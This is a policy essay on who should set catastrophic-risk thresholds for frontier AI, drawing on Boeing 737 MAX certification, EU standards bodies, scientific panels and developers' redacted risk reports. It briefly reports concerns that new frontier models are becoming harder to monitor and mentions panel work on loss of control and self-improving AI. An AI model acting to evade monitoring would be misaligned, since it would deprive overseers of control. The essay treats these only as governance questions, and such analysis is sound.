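American aviation shows how reliance on a manufacturer can go wrong even with a mature regulator. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified Boeing's 737 MAX in March 2017. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed all 346 people on board. In both, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS, new flight-control software that repeatedly pushed the nose down.

The FAA allowed certain Boeing employees to check on its behalf whether the 737 MAX's design met FAA rules, but Boeing paid them and managed their work. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) documents several failures in this arrangement.

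In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and found the result "catastrophic". The assumption in federal guidance was that pilots would respond within four seconds. Four Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about the test result, and the committee found no evidence that any of them passed it on. In 2013, Boeing staff planned to present MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might mean more certification work and pilot training. A Boeing employee who represented the FAA agreed to the plan.

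Boeing made MCAS more powerful at low speeds in March 2016. Hours later, FAA officials who didn't know about the change let the company remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. In a Boeing survey that year, 39% of the representatives who responded said they perceived "undue pressure".

Better information would not have solved every problem, because FAA managers sometimes overruled the agency's own experts and sided with Boeing, including over lightning protection on another aircraft, the 787. The report attributes the FAA's weak oversight to regulatory capture. Democratic staff wrote it with the benefit of hindsight, and they acknowledge that not every failure to pass on information broke FAA rules. They also note that aviation had become much safer over the previous two decades, when delegation was already common, so delegation doesn't inevitably lead to disaster.

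In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The Act let the FAA keep delegating certification work to manufacturers but required them to disclose safety-critical information to the agency, including details of systems that move flight controls without a pilot's command. The FAA must approve each manufacturer employee who acts for it, and the Act prohibits managers from interfering with these employees' work. It also limits what the FAA can delegate on critical systems before the agency has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react, and it protects whistleblowers at manufacturers. An expert panel created under the Act reported in 2024 that Boeing had reduced but not eliminated the opportunities for retaliation against employees who act for the FAA.

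AI developers' own evaluators are in a weaker position than the Boeing employees were. They face similar commercial pressure, and most have no formal duty to represent a regulator.

### Remedies and the links they cut

| Remedy | Dependence it reduces | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Public testing capacity | On developers' interpretation of their models | The institute still needs access to the models |
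| Compelled access | On developers' willingness to share evidence | Officials must know what to ask for |
| Auditors assigned by a third party | Of auditors on the companies they examine | Auditors may share the industry's assumptions |
| Cooling-off periods | Of officials on future employers | Fewer experts may accept public jobs |
| Whistleblower protection | On managers' control of what staff disclose | Someone must notice the problem and speak |

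Public testing and compelled access work best together. A public laboratory without a legal right to models can lose access, as AISI briefly did in September 2026, and a regulator without skilled testers may not understand what it receives. Access to original records also makes developers' advice easier to check. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts the kind of advice Crawford and Sobel studied with verifiable disclosure, in which people can withhold information but can't lie about it. A duty to hand over complete test logs makes withholding harder too. The EU already has such powers over models on its market.

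There is good evidence, from outside AI, for assigning auditors rather than letting companies choose them. In an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, Esther Duflo and colleagues compared auditors whom industrial plants chose and paid with auditors who were randomly assigned, paid from a central fund and subject to repeat checks. Their 2013 paper, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that the auditors chosen by the plants often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. The assigned auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants they audited cut their pollution.

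An AI regulator could run a similar scheme, funded by a levy on developers. Brundage and colleagues discuss this among several funding models and recommend none of them. Pollution inspectors can repeat a chimney reading with standard equipment, but two competent AI evaluators might get different results because one tried harder to draw out a model's abilities. An assigned auditor would therefore need freedom to choose its methods as well as an independent income.

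Cooling-off periods have a bigger drawback in AI than in most industries. Brundage and colleagues recommend them for moves in both directions between companies and auditors, but they estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time in specialist safety evaluation. A long ban would exclude many of the people a regulator most needs. A narrower rule could let a former OpenAI employee join the regulator immediately but bar them from rulings on OpenAI's models for a year or two. That would be fairly easy at an institute as large as AISI but much harder at a very small one.

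Whistleblower protection takes few resources, and California's SB 53 already gives it to some safety staff at AI developers. It could help when an employee knows about a worrying result that managers haven't disclosed. But in 2016, one of the FAA's representatives at Boeing raised concerns about MCAS internally and didn't tell the FAA. Legal protection is more useful if employees know which findings they must report and can send them directly to the regulator.

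None of these remedies would stop senior officials from overruling their own experts, as FAA managers did. An AI regulator could make that harder by publishing its technical staff's recommendation with the final ruling, after removing dangerous details, and requiring any official who rejects the recommendation to explain why.

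## Can technical standards bodies fix catastrophic-risk thresholds?

Regulators that don't trust developers' advice could ask a technical standards body to write the thresholds. These bodies already write detailed rules for products such as toys and lifts, and EU law gives some of those rules legal effect. But none of the main AI standards sets an acceptable level of catastrophic risk, and one is unlikely to do so soon because of how committees reach agreement.

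### How a committee makes a standard

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) write international standards. Their members are national bodies, one per country, which send experts to a joint committee on AI to draft the text. Many of these experts work for companies, which usually pay for their time.

The experts work by consensus, which doesn't require unanimity but does mean that no important interest is still firmly opposed on a substantial point. The national bodies then comment on the draft and cast one vote each. A draft passes if at least two-thirds of the participating members' votes are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against.

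Companies have no vote of their own, but their experts can delay a draft by refusing to compromise. If a committee can't agree on a numerical threshold, it may decide that each organisation should set its own.

Europe has two similar bodies, CEN and CENELEC, which set up a joint AI committee called JTC 21 in June 2021. A European standard normally goes through a public enquiry, in which anyone can comment through a national body, and then a formal vote.

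Following a standard is voluntary, but the EU can attach legal consequences to it. The European Commission asks CEN and CENELEC for a "harmonised" standard to support a law, checks the result, and publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities must then presume that a company following the standard meets the legal requirements it covers. A company can use another method, but it has to prove that the method meets those requirements, so most will probably prefer the standard.

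The European Commission has limited control over the text of a standard. In February 2026, it told the European Ombudsman that seven of its officials were registered with JTC 21 as non-voting observers. It can refuse to endorse a standard, but it says it has no power to interfere in the technical content if the standard meets the legal requirements.

### What AI standards contain on acceptable risk

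ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard on how organisations manage AI, requires each organisation to set its own criteria for telling acceptable risks from unacceptable ones. A developer could therefore follow the standard while accepting a much higher chance of catastrophe than its rivals do.

The Commission ruled ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable for the AI Act's requirement on quality management, partly because of "foundational differences" in how the two define risk. ISO defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, and a company can meet all its own objectives while still endangering other people. The Act defines risk as the probability and severity of harm.

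The first harmonised standard for the AI Act, EN 18286:2026, is also about quality management. It gives a presumption of conformity with Article 17, according to Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026). Article 17 covers a provider's internal procedures and sets no limit on risk. The Commission requested these standards for "high-risk" systems, a legal category that includes recruitment tools and medical devices, rather than for the frontier models covered by the Code of Practice. The Act allows for a future harmonised standard that could give frontier developers a presumption of conformity too.

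Such a standard would have to be more exact than most safety frameworks. In its checklist, the Commission asks for wording that leaves no room for arbitrary choices and for tests that others can reproduce. A standard that left each developer to decide what "severe" meant would probably fail. When Commission staff reviewed all the drafts in February 2025, they identified the level of detail in the technical requirements as one of the main problems.

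In the United States, NIST published a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023 that expressly does not prescribe a risk tolerance. It advises organisations to safely stop developing and deploying a system that presents catastrophic risks until they can manage those risks. Each organisation has to judge whether a risk is catastrophic and when it has become manageable.

### The Frontier Model Forum's brief

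The Frontier Model Forum is an association of frontier developers. It has no national delegations and doesn't have to hold a public enquiry, and following its documents creates no presumption of conformity. A recognised standards body may rely on engineers from the same companies, but other interested parties can comment on its drafts, and national bodies decide whether to adopt them.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes four types of threshold without recommending a level for any of them. Three are the compute, risk and capability thresholds described earlier. The fourth, taken from Meta, is an outcome threshold. A developer lists outcomes it considers intolerable, describes how someone could use a model to cause them, and tests whether its model could "uniquely enable" one of those scenarios.

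The word "uniquely" could exclude dangerous models from the threshold. If two rival models give equally good help with a biological attack, neither is the only model that enables it, so a literal reader could conclude that neither crosses the threshold.

The forum calls capability thresholds an effective compromise between compute and risk thresholds. It wants risk thresholds to come from a "multilateral discussion" among stakeholders from across the AI lifecycle. Elsewhere, the brief names developers, deployers and regulators among the participants in that lifecycle, but it is unclear whether people who might die in an attack would have a place in the discussion. The forum also doesn't say how to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, which was the hardest part of OpenAI's ruling on Astra.

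### Two court rulings on standards as law

*James Elliott Construction* (2016) began as a dispute between an Irish builder and the supplier of stone that had damaged a building. An Irish court asked the EU's Court of Justice to interpret the harmonised standard for the stone. The Court agreed, holding that a harmonised standard forms part of EU law once its reference is published in the Official Journal, even though a private body wrote it. The Court relied partly on the Commission's duty to monitor that body's work in detail and check the final draft. But the standard didn't bind the Irish court in deciding what quality of stone the contract required.

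Standards bodies earn money by selling their texts, so people have often had to pay to read rules with legal effects. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), two non-profits asked the Commission for free copies of harmonised standards, including some on toy safety. The Court found an overriding public interest in disclosing them, because people should have free access to the law.

If a harmonised standard contained a biological threshold, the public could therefore read it, and judges could settle its meaning. The rulings don't give the public the same access to the discussions that produced it. Teresa Anjinho, the European Ombudsman, wrote in *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* that the Court had taken no position on minutes or lists of participants. The Commission argues that drafts and minutes have no legal effect and that releasing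 them would harm CEN and CENELEC commercially.

Neither case tested whether a court would reject a standard because it tolerated too much danger. A judge can more easily decide whether a model meets a clear condition than whether one death in a million is an acceptable risk. The European Parliament or a member state can formally object to a harmonised standard after publication, but the Commission, which has already endorsed the standard, decides whether to withdraw it.

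### Who takes part, and who can afford to

Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius raised many of the legitimacy objections in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021). They argued that much of the Act's real rule-making would happen in standards bodies, which had little experience with fundamental rights. Engineers would be deciding questions of value that appeared to be technical, and the elected European Parliament would have no binding veto.

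Outsiders still can't easily find out who these engineers are. JTC 21's membership list doesn't give professional affiliations, and its code of conduct sometimes bars participants from revealing one another's employers. Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman that a few large companies dominated the work. The Commission replied that, according to a committee questionnaire, civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts.

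That figure doesn't settle the dispute. The Commission has no official statistics of its own, and an independent expert might be a consultant whose clients are technology companies. For this reason, the complaint asked that consultants disclose their clients.

Funding is also uneven. A large developer can pay several specialists to attend meetings for years. EU grants to the four organisations that represent small businesses, consumers, environmental groups and trade unions average about €4.2 million a year, and this covers their work on standards in every industry. The environmental organisation seems to follow the AI work but take little part in the technical discussions.

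The Commission's main defence is that turning a legal duty into a usable test takes industry expertise. It refused to apply its own expert groups' conflict-of-interest rules to standard-setting because they would exclude AI providers. This is a good reason to let those companies take part, but it doesn't explain why the experts' employers should be secret. On disclosure, the Commission said only that someone would have to assess the effect on CEN and CENELEC's business model. In November 2026, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) announced that Anjinho had asked the Commission to act on transparency.

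The system gives outsiders some influence. The small-business organisation leads the working group that hosts the draft on AI risk management, and a trade-union representative chairs the group on inclusiveness. The public enquiry allows more comment than most developers invite on their own thresholds. CEN and CENELEC also have an indirect public mandate, because the Commission gave them their task.

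International standards can also spread between countries that would never accept each other's laws. The EU has adopted an international standard on AI data quality developed under Chinese leadership, according to a report in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa on a Chinese regulator's press conference of 24 November 2026. A shared method for testing models could spread the same way, but agreement on data quality is weak evidence that China and the EU could agree on how many deaths to risk.

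### Three years and five months to the first standard

The Commission requested AI standards on 22 May 2023. By 2024, the work was going more slowly than participants had expected, according to the Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC). Experts had struggled to agree even on what some of the standards should cover. CEN and CENELEC then missed an autumn 2025 deadline and aimed for the end of 2026, according to IAPP's *European Commission misses deadline for AI Act guidance on high-risk systems*.

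CEN and CENELEC changed their procedure to try to speed up the work. Their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced that a small group of experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts, and that a draft could skip the formal vote if its public enquiry went well. In that case, the committee would deal with comments from the enquiry in the next version of the standard. The law firm CMS reports that several committee members warned the changes could undermine consensus.

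This would be a serious loss when the standard sets a catastrophic-risk threshold. If someone showed during the enquiry that a biological threshold was too lenient, the correction might have to wait for the next edition, while developers relied on the first one.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed tying the start of the high-risk rules to the availability of standards and other support, as ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) explains. Lawmakers chose fixed dates instead. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved the rules for systems such as recruitment tools from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Its reasons included late standards and late national authorities, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Defer And Clarify Obligations*.

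Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* reports that the Commission announced the first harmonised standard on 19 October 2026. Between the request and that announcement, OpenAI published its first safety framework, rewrote it and judged that a model had reached its Critical level for cybersecurity.

The comparison is a little unfair to the standards bodies. Adam Leon Smith, who chairs the AIQI Consortium, attributes the delay to the number and complexity of the standards, limited resources, the need for consensus, and requirements that no international standard covered. A committee asked to write a test of a single ability might work much faster. But models have already beaten AISI's Zero Energy test, which took only five months to build, so a standard test that took three years could be obsolete by the time it was published.

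Lawmakers can also keep a law from depending on a late standard. The AI Act lets the Commission write its own "common specifications" if a harmonised standard is inadequate. In February 2026 the Commission had no plans to use this power for the high-risk rules, though it was considering guidance to fill the gaps.

### If the law sets the level and a standard sets the test

As a compromise, elected lawmakers could decide how much danger to tolerate, and standards bodies could decide how to measure it. But the method of measurement can change the threshold.

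Suppose a law requires extra safeguards for any model that has at least a 50% chance of completing a particular simulated cyberattack. The law doesn't specify how many tries the model gets, so a standards committee decides. If a model succeeds in a share *p* of tries, and the tries are independent, its chance of succeeding at least once in *n* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

| Tries allowed | Chance that a model with a 20% single-run success rate completes the attack | Single-run success rate that triggers the law |
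|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 50% |
| 3 | 49% | 21% |
| 5 | 67% | 13% |
| 10 | 89% | 7% |

The model in the second column needs no extra safeguards if the committee allows three tries, but needs them if it allows five. The legal threshold is 50% in both cases. If a committee later cut the number of tries from ten to one, the success rate a model could have on a single run without needing extra safeguards would rise from just under 7% to just under 50%, without any lawmaker voting on the change.

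Engineers can't determine from the test alone how many tries a model should get. Attackers can often try again with little effort, but each failed attempt may alert the defenders. A committee that worried more about missing a dangerous model would allow more tries.

Lawmakers could reduce the problem by writing into law the choices that most affect the threshold, such as the number of tries, the computing budget and how to count refusals. The standard could then cover how evaluators configure the test, record each run and report uncertainty. If the committee found that a choice set in law no longer made sense, it could propose a change and explain which models the change would affect, leaving a public authority to decide whether to approve it.

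## Should scientific panels inform thresholds or prescribe them?

A scientific panel can inform a threshold by setting out the evidence and leaving the choice to others, or it can prescribe one by saying where it should be. Three international panels now assess advanced AI, and none of them prescribes capability thresholds. The International AI Safety Report and the UN's scientific panel do not recommend policy. The EU's scientific panel may make recommendations and can require the AI Office to consider acting against a model, but the panel cannot restrict the model.

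### Mandates, members and conflicts of interest

The countries that attended the first AI summit, at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023, mandated the International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio chairs. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated a representative to its advisory panel. More than 100 experts contributed, and together they had full discretion over the content. The report "does not make specific policy recommendations", according to the Australian Government's *International AI safety report 2026*. The report describes the safety frameworks that 12 companies published or updated in 2025, but leaves the choice of threshold to others.

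The UN General Assembly created its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. The panel's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (UN General Assembly, 2025) provide for an annual "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive summary report" and shorter briefs on particular subjects. Secretary-General António Guterres was responsible for finding candidates (Arab News, *UN creates artificial intelligence advisory panel*). The 40 members were chosen from more than 2,600 candidates in 140 countries (Shein, 2026, *UN Scientists Warn AI Could Cause ‘Catastrophic Harm’*). They serve three-year terms in a personal capacity and must disclose conflicts of interest (Global Solutions Initiative, *The UN Reaches AI Consensus*).

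The UN's *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (July 2026) comes very close to recommending independent assessment. It says that developers have begun to hold back models that exceed their own risk thresholds, but that these thresholds "remain defined by the developers", with no standardised evaluation or external verification. It adds that without independent assessment of the kind used for medicines and aircraft, assurance of safety "largely depends on developer goodwill".

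By contrast, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) established the EU panel to "advise and support" the AI Office, and provides for the publication of the panel's "opinions or recommendations". According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), the panel can advise on which models count as having systemic risk and help develop methods for evaluating them. The Commission appointed the panel's 60 members in June 2026 after an open call. In late November, the members were still deciding the scope of their first projects on evaluations, cyber risk, biological weapons and loss of control, according to the Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, which mentions no proposed threshold.

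| | International AI Safety Report | UN panel | EU panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Review the evidence on general-purpose AI | Review research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts | Support enforcement of the AI Act |
| Selection | Governments and international bodies nominate the advisory panel | Worldwide search led by the Secretary-General | The Commission appoints, with at most three members per country |
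| Conflicts of interest | Publishes contributors' affiliations | Members disclose conflicts | No job or compromising contract with an AI provider; public declarations |
| Power over developers | None | None | None directly, but it can alert the AI Office and request information through it |

The EU panel's detailed rules on conflicts of interest restrict an expert's own ties to developers but don't expressly mention those of the expert's employer. The contributor list in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* shows that at least one member of the panel then worked at Apollo Research, which OpenAI has since chosen as an embedded assessor. Members must declare any interest that others could reasonably see as compromising, and the Commission considers conflicts when it assigns tasks. It could therefore keep such a member from working on OpenAI's models.

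The panel is less independent of the Commission, which appoints its members for two-year terms and can reappoint them. The AI Office and the Commission's research service provide the secretariat, which must agree to the panel's rules of procedure. A member who hoped for a second term might hesitate to send the AI Office an unwelcome warning.

The panels are not fully independent of each other, because Bengio co-chairs the UN panel, sits on the EU one, and chairs the International AI Safety Report. If all three agreed on where a threshold should be, their agreement would be somewhat weaker evidence than it looked, although each draws on dozens of other experts.

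### The EU panel's qualified alert

A qualified alert is a formal warning from the scientific panel to the AI Office about a general-purpose model. Under Article 90 of the EU AI Act, *Alerts of systemic risks by the scientific panel*, the panel can issue one if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or that it meets the legal conditions for a model with systemic risk. The second ground could cover a developer that had failed to declare such a model.

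At least half the members plus one must vote for an alert, currently 31 of 60. The panel can prepare an alert on its own initiative, so the AI Office can't keep a model off the panel's agenda. But members receive pay only for tasks the office has requested, so they would apparently have to do this work unpaid.

Once the office has a complete alert, it has two weeks to decide whether to request information, evaluate the model or order the developer to take action. If it decides to do none of these, it must close the alert. It can also ask the panel for more information. The alert then doesn't count as complete until the panel supplies it, so a decision could take longer than two weeks.

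Suppose 31 panel members had concluded from AISI's Zero Energy test that GPT-6.2 Astra posed a concrete risk to European networks. The AI Office would have had to consider their alert. It might have demanded more evidence about the model's safeguards, or closed the alert because the public version was better protected than the one AISI tested. OpenAI could have kept selling the model unless the Commission used its separate power to restrict it.

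An alert is more than advice because the office has to make a decision in response. It is less than a ruling because it places no duty on the developer, and the Act says only that the Commission "may" use its powers. The office doesn't even have to give reasons for closing an alert. (It does have to give them if it refuses to request information for the panel, a request that needs the support of a third of the members.)

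Members also face inductive risk when they decide how strong a suspicion must be to justify a warning, but a false alarm might only take up some of the office's time and require the developer to answer a few questions.

The panel doesn't appear to have issued an alert by 25 November 2026. Neither the European Commission's page on the panel nor its account of the November meeting mentions one. The panel could still have issued one without it being published, because the list of documents that the secretariat must publish doesn't expressly include alerts.

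The Commission once expected alerts to be more important. Bertuzzi (2025) reported that it planned to rely on them from August 2025 to August 2026, the year before its enforcement powers began. But the panel had no members until June 2026, so it couldn't have issued any alerts for the first ten months.

The panel's influence so far has been less formal. On 9 October it held a special meeting on loss of control, AI that improves itself, and whether people can still monitor new models. It then contributed questions to the Commission's requests for information from OpenAI and Anthropic, which it could do without the majority needed for an alert. According to press coverage that Uuk summarises, those requests also covered reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

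### How governments chose the limits on global warming

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which two UN bodies founded in 1988, is the usual model for a panel that informs policy without prescribing it. Its scientists assess published research and don't conduct their own. Governments nominate experts as authors and approve the summary of each report line by line. A government finds it harder to disown findings after approving the text, but the process also gives every government a chance to soften them.

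In the 1992 UN climate convention, governments agreed to prevent "dangerous" human interference with the climate without deciding how much warming would be dangerous. In its 2001 assessment, the IPCC left that decision to political processes, treating it as a value judgment that science could inform but not settle.

The limit of 2 degrees Celsius above pre-industrial temperatures had less formal origins. The economist William Nordhaus used the figure in the 1970s as a rough guide to how much warming might be safe. EU ministers adopted it as a goal in 1996, and governments took it up at the UN climate summits in Copenhagen in 2009 and Cancún in 2010. The Copenhagen Accord presented this political choice as "the scientific view" of how far warming should be limited, although the IPCC had never recommended 2 degrees.

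Governments committed to trying to limit global warming to 1.5 degrees before they asked scientists for a full account of what that would involve. Small island states, which could lose much of their land to rising seas, wanted that limit. In the Paris Agreement of 2015, governments promised to keep warming well below 2 degrees and to pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5. Researchers had published relatively few studies of how the world could meet the lower figure, so governments at the Paris summit invited the IPCC to write a special report on it, which appeared in October 2018.

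The special report projected that 70–90% of warm-water coral reefs would disappear at 1.5 degrees of warming and more than 99% at 2 degrees, and that seas would rise about 10 centimetres less by 2100 under the stricter limit. Staying near 1.5 degrees would require net-zero carbon dioxide emissions around 2050, roughly 20 years earlier than for 2 degrees. With these figures, governments can see much more clearly what they are choosing between, though they still have to decide how much a reef is worth and who should pay to save it.

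### The case for going further

The climate example also supports letting scientists prescribe thresholds. Governments took 17 years to turn "dangerous" interference into a number at Copenhagen, and they may not have that long with AI. The Seoul ministers didn't agree on AI thresholds by their own deadline. A panel could probably work faster. The UN panel published its brief on the Hugging Face breach about ten weeks after the attack, although describing an incident is easier than agreeing on a threshold.

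Politicians may also lack the will to choose. At the launch of the July report, Guterres told governments "do not wait", according to UN News (2026), but governments can agree with that without taking any specific action. If the panel had named a numerical threshold, everyone could see which governments enforced it and which models exceeded it. Developers would also know what to prepare for.

The main objection to panels prescribing thresholds is that nobody has given them the right to decide how much danger other people should accept. The General Assembly asked the UN panel for a non-prescriptive report, so the panel would exceed its mandate if it announced a threshold. Expert bodies in some other fields set limits, but they need a law or treaty to give them that power.

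Prescription could also make governments less willing to accept the evidence. The IPCC does not prescribe policy, yet the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait refused to "welcome" its 1.5-degree report at the UN climate summit in December 2018. A government whose companies would be hurt by an AI threshold has a similar motive to attack the panel that proposed it.

The panels' leaders sometimes take political positions. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bengio, who co-chairs the UN panel, called for licensing frontier AI when he addressed the Council. He may be right, and scientists shouldn't have to give up their opinions to serve on a panel. But governments that oppose licensing may now suspect that the panel's findings reflect his views, even when the other 39 members support the findings.

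A threshold can also conceal disagreement. The UN panel's July report represents a "broad consensus", and no member has to endorse every point in it. That approach works less well for a single threshold, which readers can't accept in part, than for a long review of evidence, where they can accept one finding and question another.

Suppose a panel of 60 votes on whether a model needs stronger safeguards. A member votes yes only if they think that the model can carry out a certain attack and that this ability is too dangerous to leave unrestricted.

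| Members | Can the model do it? | Is the ability too dangerous? | Are stronger safeguards needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 20 | Yes | No | No |
| 20 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes, 40 to 20 | Yes, 40 to 20 | No, 40 to 20 |

Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. If the panel published only its final vote, the public would learn that two-thirds of the experts saw no need for stronger safeguards, but not that two-thirds thought the model could carry out the attack. It would be more useful for the panel to publish its answers to the first question and leave the second to a public authority.

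Letting scientific panels prescribe thresholds wouldn't solve the problem of enforcement either. Governments chose the Paris Agreement's temperature limits themselves, yet 2024 was the first calendar year more than 1.5°C warmer than the pre-industrial average. (One such year doesn't breach the limit, which refers to a longer average.) There is little reason to think governments would have cut emissions faster if scientists had chosen the limit.

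### Several thresholds with their consequences

A panel could avoid both vagueness and prescription by setting out several possible thresholds and estimating the consequences of each. The IPCC did something similar when it compared 1.5 and 2 degrees of warming. For cyberattacks, a panel might produce a table like this one, in which all the numbers are invented.

| Success rate in a simulated attack that triggers safeguards | Current models affected | Yearly chance that a model below the threshold enables a severe attack |
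|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9 | 0.1–0.5% |
| 25% | 5 | 0.3–2% |
| 50% | 2 | 0.5–5% |

A government could then decide whether the lower risk was worth restricting seven more models. The panel would need to explain that the ranges in the last column overlap because the experts are unsure how many attackers there are and how skilled they are, which affects all three estimates. A stricter threshold would be safer under any given assumption about attackers, but without this explanation a careless reader might think the choice of threshold made no difference.

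Whoever chooses the options still has some influence over the decision. People often prefer a middle option to an extreme one, so a panel that favoured 25% could make it more attractive by also offering 5% and 50%. Governments should therefore be able to ask for other options, as they did when they asked the IPCC about 1.5 degrees.

In some areas, AI researchers don't have good enough evidence for this approach. A degree of temperature will mean the same thing in 2050, but a simulated cyberattack can become too easy a test within months. For biological weapons, a panel might be able to offer only a range of expert opinion. It should still publish that range, because a government needs to know how uncertain the experts are to decide sensibly how cautious to be.

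The EU panel could produce such a table at the AI Office's request. It could also announce in advance which test results would lead it to vote on a qualified alert. That would make it harder for the panel to stay silent if a model produced those results.

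## Can thresholds be legitimate if their criteria are secret?

A capability threshold can be legitimate even if some of the material behind it is secret, but the people it is meant to protect need to know where the limit is. A developer or regulator can publish or withhold the wording of the threshold, the test and pass mark used to apply it, the results, and the reasoning behind a ruling. Suppose a threshold covers models that significantly help amateurs make a pathogen. An evaluator might give a model 40 laboratory problems and decide that it crosses the threshold if it answers at least 24 correctly. The evaluator could publish the wording, the pass mark and the model's score without revealing the problems.

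### What Anthropic discloses about one threshold

Anthropic's threshold for AI that automates AI research shows how much disclosure can vary within a single threshold.

| Item | What the public can see |
|---|---|
| Wording | All of it, with a log of changes |
| Test and pass mark | One pass mark, a doubling in the rate of AI progress, but not which tests will decide whether a model has reached it |
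| Results | A summary, with redactions |
| Reasoning | The conclusion and part of the argument |

The threshold is fairly exact. In Anthropic's example, developers would normally triple both their computing power and the efficiency of their algorithms in a year, a ninefold gain. Doubling that rate would mean two years' progress in one, or an 81-fold gain. But Anthropic has not specified the tests, which makes them harder to question than redacted ones, because it promises to disclose every redaction in its public risk reports and to aim to justify each one briefly.

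The policy names legal compliance, intellectual property, public safety and privacy as reasons to redact, and allows others. Anthropic withheld an entire appendix from its February 2026 report. In August it withheld all details of one incident, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also shows how a summary can mislead without being false. The public version said that AI had made the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below 2. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". A reader of the public version could easily have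 thought the company was further from doubling its research speed than its own staff believed.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, read the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low. It also thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

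On the same day, METR published a broader study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The study estimated that capabilities were advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Ajeya Cotra of METR concluded from the study that Anthropic had apparently crossed its threshold. Because the range is so wide, deciding whether the threshold has been crossed depends heavily on how someone interprets the underlying evidence. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. The public therefore knows the threshold but can't properly check whether Anthropic has reached it.

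### What the law lets developers withhold

California's *SB 53* requires large frontier developers to publish how they define and assess their thresholds. When they release a new model, they must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and the results. A developer may redact whatever is "necessary to protect" its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must "describe the character and justification of the redaction" as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted information for five years.

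The law firm ZwillGen warns developers that excessive redaction could undercut their disclosures, and that misleading statements could now make them liable. But SB 53 doesn't require prior approval for redactions, and it sets no date for publishing the redacted information. If a developer calls its pass mark a trade secret, a reader can't easily tell whether it is one. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) had recommended combining published information with independent verification of safety claims. SB 53 requires publication but doesn't require an independent assessor to read the redacted passages.

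The EU's Code of Practice requires less disclosure to the public but much more to the regulator. Signatories must publish a "summarised version" of their frameworks and of their reports on each model, but only "if and insofar as is necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". They can remove "sensitive commercial information" and anything whose publication would weaken their safeguards. The summary of a model report needs only "high-level descriptions" of the results and safeguards. A provider may not have to publish a summary at all if the model is at least as safe as a similar one it has already assessed.

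The AI Office gets the full framework and a detailed report on each model. The report must explain why the provider considers the risks acceptable, how large its safety margins are and which foreseeable conditions would undermine that judgment. A provider could therefore give the office an exact pass mark for biological risk while telling the public only that it has risk tiers for biology. The office could challenge the pass mark, but outsiders would have trouble finding out whether it had.

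Developers' own policies also allow some secrecy. According to *From Risk Framework to Public Claim* (Samadi, 2026), OpenAI's framework lets the company redact or summarise disclosures to protect safety or intellectual property, and Google DeepMind reserves some disclosures about serious unmitigated risks for governments and other organisations.

### Good reasons for secrecy

Publishing true information can cause harm, a risk known as an information hazard. A good biological test contains the questions an attacker would most need answered, and a model's correct answers might work as instructions. An amateur could also learn from detailed results which stages of an attack to leave to the model and which to hire help for. These hazards may last for decades, because nobody can withdraw a method for making a pathogen once it is published.

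A cybersecurity test result may include working code that exploits a flaw in widely used software. Publishing the result before the maker has fixed the flaw would endanger everyone who uses the software. The result is much less dangerous after most users have installed the fix.

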